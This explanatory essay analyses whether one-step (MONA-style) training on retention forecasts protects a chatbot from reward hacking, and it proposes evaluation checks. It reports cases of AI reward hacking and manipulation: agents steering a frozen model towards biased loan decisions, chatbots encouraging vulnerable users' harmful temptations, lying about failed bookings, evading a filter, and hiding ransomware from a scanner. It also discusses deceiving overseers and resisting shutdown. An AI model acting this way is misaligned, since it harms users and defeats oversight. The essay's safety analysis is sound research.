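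The user plays the same role here as the frozen decision model. Training changes neither, but both respond to what the policy writes. A cliffhanger works because the user takes the second step by coming back, so the policy can earn the full reward without learning a second step itself.

One difference favours version A. The loan experiment tried each new summary on the frozen model, so training could reinforce a trick as soon as the agent produced it by chance. Version A's forecaster is never given data on how anyone responds to a new reply.

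### A trick that needs one trained step or two

Whether the loan experiment shows multi-step reward hacking depends on the definition. By the team's definition it does, because neither the summary nor the decision earns the reward alone. But the agent had to learn only one step, the summary, so the result looks like single-step reward hacking. A horizon of one prevents an agent from learning to coordinate two of its own steps, which this experiment did not require.

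Farquhar and colleagues also measured how much the agents in the main experiment relied on coordination. They gave each agent's summaries to a frozen model and compared its score with the agent's own:

$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

A low value means that the summaries work almost as well for a model that was never trained to use them.

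The MONA agents had an advantage of about 50%, which means that when they scored 0.4, the frozen model earned about 0.2 from the same summaries. The MONA agents wrote neutral summaries and had learned to make better decisions from them.

The ordinary agents' advantage was low at first, which means their first trick also worked on an untrained reader. The advantage then grew to about the same level as MONA's. By then, the ordinary agents had learned a better trick, which depended on information that they used in their later decisions better than a frozen model did.

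Approval from a frozen model encourages the first of these tricks but does not reward the agent for preparing the second. The same should hold for version A. Its first replies can exploit how users and the older chatbot already behave. They get no extra reward for setting up a conversation that only the new policy can exploit, because the frozen forecaster still predicts outcomes as if the older chatbot will take over.

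Version C weakens this protection because each month its forecaster learns from conversations that the new policy finished. If January's policy has become good at stretching out a promise, February's forecaster can give a higher score to replies that make one. February's policy may then improve its follow-ups, and March's forecaster can learn from those. Over several refits, the policy and the forecaster could build up a coordinated strategy even though the training horizon is always one. No one has shown this happening with a chatbot, but it follows from replacing one frozen policy with a newer one at each refit.

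### Six ways to produce approval

The scale of approval sources mentioned earlier has six steps, which Farquhar and colleagues list in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. **Prediction with the overseer's own plan.** The overseer considers how they would finish the task themselves and approves an action if it would help. The agent can't benefit from a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out.
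2. **Prediction of the action's value.** The overseer judges how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. Evaluating a plan is often easier than inventing one, so this allows more strategies. The team expects it to be the right choice in many cases and regards the rewards in its main experiments as examples.
3. **Delegation to a more powerful predictor.** The overseer asks a prediction market or a research team. The predictor may understand the plan, but the overseer has to trust it to report what matters.
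4. **Simulated outcomes with the overseer finishing.** The overseer completes the task in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and uses the resulting reward. An agent can then gain by steering the overseer into completing a trick unawares. The frozen loan model demonstrates this problem.
5. **Simulated outcomes with the agent finishing.** The agent completes the task in a simulator. If the simulator were perfect, the incentives would be similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.
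6. **Recreating reinforcement learning.** The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer turns the final result into a reward for the earlier action.

Making approval depend more on outcomes should let the agent earn more reward but make the method less safe. The team left it to others to test this prediction in a realistic setting.

They don't discuss return forecasters, so the earlier comparison of versions A, B and C with this scale was an inference, and so is this fuller one:

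| Version | Closest step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, with some of the problems of 4 | The forecaster predicts without observing the reply's results, but it learned from episodes that the older chatbot finished |
| B | Between 3 and 6, usually closer to 6 | The reward includes a week of the user's real behaviour and predicts only the remainder |
| C | 3 within a month, moving towards 6 over several refits | Results of the policy's own replies change later forecasts |
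| D | None | It adds rewards together, so it isn't one-step training |
| E | As A during training | Real retention affects the choice of checkpoint, which the scale doesn't cover |

Version D resembles the ordinary agents in the main experiments, which received the same reward at each step as the MONA agents. The harm came from adding those rewards together. A developer who moves from version A to version D also starts adding rewards together, even if the forecaster doesn't change.

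Version B raises the question of how much an overseer may observe. In the comments under the announcement, one of the researchers recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action when an agent operates a computer, such as the page that opens if the agent clicks the wrong link. The researcher thinks this is mostly safe and would prevent silly mistakes.

In a chat, the immediate result would be the user's next message. The cliffhanger works partly by getting the user to ask "What's the flaw?", so even feedback from that one message could reward manipulation. Feedback from a whole week of the user's behaviour gives the policy many more ways to earn approval by influencing the user.

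### Are prediction markets acceptable?

The team has given different answers about whether overseers may use powerful predictors. Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets among the high-effort ways to produce approval, and the announcement post also permits markets and "a large-scale forecasting exercise". But the third step of the scale comes with a warning that a trick can win a market's approval without the overseer learning that it is a trick. A few months later, the researchers said that the person giving approval may not use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to predict the future and then rate the outcome.

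The disagreement arises because MONA has two requirements that usually go together: approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action, and a trusted person should be able to understand why the action is good. A market can meet the first, since it produces a price before the action has any consequences, but it may still fail the second. When a commenter raised this, one of the researchers agreed that with a market you can no longer say that individual humans understand the strategy.

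Version A's forecaster has the same weakness, since its score for the cliffhanger doesn't reveal why the user returns.

Farquhar and colleagues also exclude step-by-step rewards that are "reverse-engineered from outcomes". This arguably applies to version A, because its developers scored each reply by working backwards from which users returned. The developers could object that those outcomes followed the older chatbot's replies, not the new policy's. But the frozen loan model wasn't the policy under training either, and using it to finish the episodes still brought the problem back.

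A more accurate forecaster won't solve this, because it only gives the policy a better estimate of the frozen policy's value function, which is the reward that failed in the loan experiment.

A person could consider the forecast and then decide the reward. One suggestion in the comments is that people compare possible next steps and mark down any whose reasoning they can't follow, even correct ones. In the café example, an overseer could see the forecast and still reject a reply whose only advantage was that it left out half of the answer. This would slow training or require another model to imitate the overseer, and that model would need checking too.

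### A learned overseer in Camera Dropbox

Having an overseer judge every action is expensive, so developers are likely to train a model to do it instead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test whether this learned approval keeps MONA's protection. Heath, an independent researcher, rebuilt the public code so that different kinds of approval could be swapped in.

Heath first used the original team's released results. These confirm the contrast between ordinary training and MONA with exact approval, but they are not an independent replication.

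For the new experiments, Heath fitted two simple classifiers to examples from the grid world. One predicted the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the chance that it belonged to the camera trick. The approval was the difference:

$$r^A = P(\text{intended}) - P(\text{hacked})$$

Some versions also had a calibration step, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match how often the events occur. The best run used 512 examples, a horizon of one, and 1,536 training steps.

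| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, released results | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released results | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval, Heath's run | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. It rarely pushed even one box into the hole as intended, so it may have been too incompetent to block the camera and score twice. Heath acknowledges this and notes that longer training could either improve the agent or bring the cheating back. Most configurations also had only one run, so chance could account for much of the difference between them.

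A useful control would be ordinary reinforcement learning stopped after the same 1,536 steps. The zero would be more encouraging if that agent had learned the camera trick by then, whereas if it hadn't, we could learn nothing about the learned approval from the zero.

Even a successful long run would not address the main difficulty with return forecasts. Heath trained classifiers on examples that distinguished the trick from the intended behaviour, and subtracted the predicted chance of the trick when calculating approval. The café forecaster has no such labels, and every return counts as a success. To copy Heath's design, the café developers would need examples of manipulative replies and a second model to detect them. They could then subtract the second model's prediction from the forecast, but only for the kinds of manipulation they had labelled.

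Heath leaves tests in areas such as content recommendation, and approval based on completed episodes, for later work. These two extensions would reveal the most about forecast rewards.

### The experiment still missing

None of these experiments used a forecaster fitted to deployment logs. The MONA experiments used rules, language-model ratings, an exact value function and a frozen policy's results, and Heath used classifiers trained on labelled behaviour. Jiang and colleagues, in their negotiation study, and Han and colleagues, in their study of predicted hearts, did train language models on forecasts learned from conversations, but neither study was designed to test multi-step reward hacking.

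The loan environment would allow a first test that takes fairly little work. Researchers could record a few thousand applications, summaries and decisions from an untrained model, then fit a forecaster that predicts the decision's score from the application and summary. They would freeze the forecaster, train a new agent's summaries on its predictions with a horizon of one, and change the nationality on new applications as before. If the decisions depended on nationality, the agent would have learned to produce that effect from the old outcomes through the forecaster alone.

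The test would need a second group of agents whose approval came from completed episodes, as in the original experiment. If those agents cheated and the agents trained on forecasts did not, the researchers would then have to check the forecaster on the new summaries. It might have blocked the trick because its training data contained nothing similar, or it might have been too inaccurate for the agents to learn anything from it. Refitting it on the agents' own episodes, as in version C, would show whether the protection lasts.

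A test on a deployed chatbot would be much harder to interpret. In the loan environment, the researchers know which fact the decisions should ignore, and they can change it without changing anything else. With real users, they would have to decide which reasons for returning are acceptable and find a way to measure them separately. They would also have to wait 30 days for those measurements, a delay the forecaster was meant to avoid.

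## Which checks matter for which harms

In the table below, "pass" means that a version of the café chatbot counts as myopic by that test. The last column is the same for every version because we can't tell from a training setup how the trained policy reasons.

| Version | Objective | Training signal | Causal influence | Policy's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Unknown |
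| B | Pass | Fail | Fail, over the user's following week | Unknown |
| C | Pass | Pass within a month, fail over several | Pass for one reply, but refits add a slower path | Unknown |
| D | Fail | Fail | Fail, over the user's later messages | Unknown |
| E | Pass | Pass for the training run, fail for the release process | Pass for one reply, but selection adds a slower path | Unknown |

Version B passes the first test but fails the next two because its single reward depends on a week of the user's behaviour. Version E is trained exactly as version A is, but its release process fails the training-signal test because the developers use retention to choose which checkpoint to release. Version A passes three tests, but its policy may still plan for the user's next visit.

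How much these tests matter depends on the harm. The next table shows how much less likely each of four harms is when a policy passes a given test.

| Harm | Objective | Training signal | Causal influence | Policy's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flattering or manipulative reply | No help | Some help against tricks missing from the old logs | Some help against the same tricks | No help |
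| A plan spread over several turns | Helps | Helps | Helps most | Helps |
| Dependence that nobody planned | Little help | Some help | Little help | No help |
| Deceiving overseers now for freedom later | Removes one reward for it | Removes one reward for it | Removes one reward for it | Helps most |

### One flattering or manipulative reply

No test excludes this harm. Training on thumbs-ups has a horizon of one step and still produces flattery. Version A passes the tests for training signal and causal influence but still writes cliffhangers, and a policy that acts purely from habit writes them without considering consequences. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because preferring an agreeable reply to a truthful one takes only one step.

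The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how this kind of fault can get through a release process. Each change in the update looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in a small live test liked it. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

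The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks behind that update record what users think of a reply soon after they read it. A retention forecast predicts whether they come back, whatever they thought of the reply. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished New York Times report, suggests that return visits would not have exposed the problem that the clicks missed. Four employees said that the version that stood out in live testing, known internally as HH, made users more likely to come back daily, so return visits and users' preferences favoured the same model. Return after a month could still differ from daily return during a live test, because irritation with flattery may take longer to build up.

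In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced much worse behaviour under controlled conditions. They had a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process.

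In the therapy environment, each conversation consists of one message and one reply. Users describe a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft. Some of them reward the chatbot for encouraging it, and the chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users exploitable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To see why so few users are enough, suppose that 98% of users rate honest advice 8 and encouragement 3, and that the other 2% do the reverse. A policy that is always honest averages 7.9, and one that tells the two groups apart averages 8.0. That gain would be easy to miss in an overall average. But in conversations with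 the exploitable users, encouragement raises the reward from 3 to 8, so training reinforces it.

In the therapy environment, as in version A, a frozen model reads the text and predicts a reaction, the policy receives that prediction as its reward, and no real person takes part. But the therapy model predicts an immediate rating, while version A's model predicts a return visit. A return forecaster that reads the whole conversation has access to similar cues about who is easy to influence, so the policy could learn to target those people in the same way. No experiment has tested this with return forecasts.

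Two studies from 2026 differ on how much training on human preferences contributes to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures "reward tilt", roughly how far the reward favours agreement. Across several models and datasets, the tilt predicted which way behaviour drifted. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that sycophancy arises mainly in earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. The two findings are compatible if preference training amplifies sycophancy that is already there. Neither study used retention forecasts, but evaluators should still compare the trained policy with the model it started from, or they may blame the forecaster for sycophancy the model already had.

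An evaluator can also measure tilt in a return forecaster before anyone trains a policy on it. This takes many pairs of replies to the same message, one candid and one using the suspect technique:

$$\text{tilt} = \text{average of } \big[F(\text{suspect reply}) - F(\text{candid reply})\big]$$

In the café example, the tilt is +0.06 for flattery and +0.14 for the cliffhanger. Replacing the forecasts with real return rates changes these figures to −0.02 and +0.12. The tilt towards flattery therefore comes from forecasting error, while most of the tilt towards cliffhangers reflects real return rates.

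### A plan spread over several turns

The tests are more useful against multi-turn plans. The objective test catches version D, which credits early replies with the forecasts for later ones. The causal influence test also catches version B, where the reply can affect the reward through the user's week.

Even if that test is passed, a forecaster can still reward the first half of a trick if users or the older chatbot reliably supplied the second half, much as the frozen loan model did in the MONA experiment.

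Two of Williams and colleagues' environments last two turns. The researchers scored each conversation by its average rating and reinforced every reply in the highest-scoring ones, which makes these environments more like version D. In one, the chatbot tries to book a ticket with a tool that always fails, and the user can't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea in this weather.

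The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. This isn't much reassurance, because training at those longer horizons was unstable. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

Some developers will want a horizon somewhere between one reply and a whole conversation. Farquhar and colleagues offer a version of MONA for this, in which the policy maximizes

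$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I_j \;+\; r^A_{i+M+1}\Big]$$

Here $r^I_j$ is the immediate reward at step $j$, $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, and $M$ is how many further steps count. Rewards more than $M$ steps later don't count towards the current action, but they can still affect it indirectly. If each reply gets credit for the next one, training adapts the first reply to a second reply that it has already adapted to the third. Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting dynamics are hard to predict but probably more benign than direct optimization over the whole conversation.

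They also advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### Dependence that nobody planned

A chatbot can make people dependent without any plan to, if the forecaster has learned that dependent people come back. This harm therefore depends mainly on what the developers chose to predict and which conversations they used.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* defines the usual target, a retention reward, as 1 if the user returns or takes any action within a set time and 0 otherwise. The reward is the same whether someone comes back because yesterday's advice worked or because they can't stop checking the app.

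Nie and colleagues judged Meta's AI characters by two similar measures. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a person uses the characters, and depth is how much they are used by people who use them at all. Seven of the eight versions tested after launch improved on the version before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Over the whole project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Users may have benefited from these changes, but neither breadth nor depth measures whether they did.

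More use may not mean more benefit. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, and that people who saw the chatbot as a friend were more likely to experience negative effects. These are correlations, and unhappy people may use chatbots more. A return forecaster scores heavy use as a success whichever way the causation runs. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also cites research in which sycophantic models promoted dependence, and notes that developers tend to gain from the extra engagement while users bear the risks.

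Some users were also strongly attached to ChatGPT before the April update. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the same New York Times report, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails in March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

Return data can also count against flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses users' posts and finds that some people who notice sycophancy stop conversing with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks. A forecaster trained on these users' data would give flattery a lower score for them.

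In version C, however, their departure could make matters worse. Suppose that 30 of 100 users notice flattery, and that they return 30% of the time after a flattering reply and 70% after a candid one. The other 70 return 80% of the time after a flattering reply and 60% after a candid one. At first, 65% of all users return after flattery and 63% after candour. After one month of flattery, 9 of the 30 and 56 of the 70 remain. If no new users arrive, 73% of this group will return after flattery and 61% after candour, so the next refit will favour flattery much more strongly.

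Version A avoids this drift because its forecaster never receives data from the new user base, so passing the check on the training signal helps somewhat. But if the older chatbot had already driven the same people away, version A starts from distorted data.

### Deceiving overseers now for freedom later

This harm first drew safety researchers to myopia, and only the test of the policy's own reasoning addresses it directly.

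If a policy passes the other three tests, no update rewards it for giving up some score now to gain something later. But a policy that already has a distant goal and writes whatever the forecaster favours could still pass. Farquhar and colleagues give the same caveat about MONA, which removes the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning but not one that comes from a character the developers gave the model.

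Reading the policy's written reasoning may not settle the matter. Williams and colleagues gave one of their manipulative models a private scratchpad, which it had not used in training. The model almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. In rare cases it wrote down a harmful motive. The researchers call the justifications motivated reasoning and warn that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its decisions.

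Using a check as part of the reward can also ruin the check. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money that discovers it can send ransomware by email. A scanner on outgoing code would catch the ransomware. If the developers trained the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. An agent trained with MONA would have no reason to do this, because compressing the code wouldn't look any better to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating bacteria with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

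### Does predicting an outcome bring its dangers back?

A longer-running disagreement between Ngo and Shah bears on all four harms. Shah grants that one-step training need not produce a short-sighted policy, and that a perfect approval score can be converted into a long-horizon reward. But Shah argues that a small mistake in an ordinary reward can encourage a catastrophe, whereas a small mistake in an overseer's approval of single actions probably won't. For example, a boat-racing program earned points by going round in circles, which a person judging each move would not have approved.

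Ngo answers with the example of an agent that collects berries. If it earns a point per berry, it has reason to acquire things that help it collect more, such as resources or power, and to prevent anyone from switching it off. These are *instrumental goals*, which are useful for almost any aim. If a supervisor instead approves actions that seem likely to lead to more berries, the same actions are useful and the supervisor can predict that they are, so the agent learns the same instrumental goals. Ngo argues that most approval scores may be harmless, but that this doesn't help if the harmless ones can't be used to train an agent to do the job.

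Shah replies that if a supervisor saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries, the supervisor would disapprove and the agent would stop. Ngo points out that a supervisor who notices the attempt could equally well give it a low reward. Shah answers that people are better at approving actions than at designing rewards.

Another participant doubted that approval would produce a dangerous policy, because many separate judgements would all have to favour the same goal. Ngo thinks they would, because the supervisor judges each action by whether it leads to that goal.

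Ngo and Shah largely agreed that their dispute comes down to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thinks they can, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and usually don't need a forecast to reject a plan to kill one person for organs that would save five. Shah also expects the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo is thinking of agents that find strategies nobody has thought of, which an overseer can judge by little except their predicted results.

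A forecaster fitted to retention is like Ngo's berry supervisor, except that it scores return visits instead of berries. It predicts whether a reply will bring the user back, but it can't reject a reply for how it does so. Shah's main defence assumes an overseer who can reject replies on those grounds. Part of Shah's argument about small mistakes does hold in version A, because an error of 0.06 in one score stays 0.06, whereas in version D it adds up over the conversation. The cliffhanger's high score is a different problem, because it predicts retention almost exactly but retention is the wrong thing to predict.

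Developers could add the missing refusal, and Williams and colleagues tested a version of this by using a separate language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four variants was clearly the best. In the booking environment, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and politics environments, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. Shah's supervisor would have to recognize harmful behaviour more reliably than this filter did.

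### The case for showing the overseer more of the future

Some researchers think the problem with immediate feedback is that it contains too little information about what happens later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. With ratings taken straight after the conversation, training raised users' satisfaction, but the real benefit to them fell below zero. For example, when a user needed a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot learned to say that televisions had it when none did.

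Their remedy is *hindsight simulation*. A simulated user decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and only then does the evaluator rate the advice. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

$$\text{immediate: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $U$ is how well things are likely to turn out for the user. In the first formula, the average runs over what the user believes, $b$, and the chatbot can improve it by making the user too optimistic. In the second, it runs over a separate model of the world, $P$. The chatbot's words then matter only through what the user goes on to do.

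Liang and colleagues tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, questioned a chatbot, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, which counted as regret. The benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

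| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings barely differ, so a developer relying on thumbs-ups would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. On a separate benchmark, hindsight training reduced a measure of sycophancy from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

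Farquhar and colleagues reply that this approach addresses a single-step problem but allows multi-step ones, as their loan experiment with outcome-based approval shows. For future systems much more capable than people, they would rather have overseers predict outcomes and deal with sycophancy separately, for instance with tools that help people judge answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

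The two experiments' outcomes measured different things, which may explain more of their disagreement than the amount of foresight does. In both, a model that training doesn't change acts on what the policy wrote. In the shop, the final score reflects whether the buyer got what they needed, so a chatbot that steers buyers towards a high score is helping them. In the loan data, decisions based on nationality scored higher, so steering the decision model towards a high score did harm.

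A retention forecast fails this condition even if it is accurate, because a cliffhanger changes whether the user returns, which is the outcome being scored, whereas a sales pitch doesn't change whether a television has 8K. To use the method that worked in the shop, the café developers would have to simulate whether the café covers its rent and reward advice that leads to a better decision about the café.

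### The order of the checks

An evaluator should check the forecaster first, because no result on the four tests makes up for a reward that favours harmful replies. The remaining checks are ordered roughly by effort, with the easiest and most conclusive first.

1. **Score matched replies.** The evaluator gives the forecaster pairs of candid and suspect replies and calculates the tilt, separately for users who seem lonely, gullible or in distress, since an average can hide 2% of users. The release should stop if a reply that a careful adviser would reject scores higher than the candid one and nothing else in the process can refuse it. Version A of the café chatbot fails at this point.

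2. **Read the horizon from the training code.** The release should stop if training adds up forecasts of the same outcome over several turns, as version D does. The developers can reward changes in the forecast instead and train again.

3. **Trace every route from users back to the policy.** The evaluator draws the causal diagram and adds the refits and the choice of checkpoint. If users' later behaviour enters the reward directly, as in version B, the release should stop until someone has examined which ways of influencing that behaviour would pay. In versions C and E, approval should lapse at every refit or new selection, and the first check should start again. Developers who can't say which conversations went into a refit haven't passed.

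4. **Compare the trained policy with the model it started from.** Standard benchmarks aren't enough. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and mixing in safety data improved the scores without removing much of the harm. The evaluator should use prompts like those in training, and send the same request from users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem. The release should stop if the policy treats the vulnerable users worse. A reward that rises suspiciously fast also calls for a halt. Nie and colleagues now aim for their reward model to prefer a new version about 60% of the time and treat 65% as the limit. They also watch for disagreement between reward models, because the one fitted to internal conversations preferred their failed twelfth version only 43.7% of the time.

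5. **Test how the policy reasons.** The evaluator varies what the policy believes about the forecaster and about the later effects of its score. The release should stop if the policy gives up some of its current score to gain influence later, or behaves well only when it believes that someone is checking. Finding nothing is weak evidence, so it shouldn't count as a reason to give the policy new powers, such as access to users' email or to the company's training systems.

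6. **Run a small live test that measures more than return.** The developers should ask users later whether the advice helped and whether they regret following it. Expert testers need the authority to block the release at this stage. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed itself to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the live test looks good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement.
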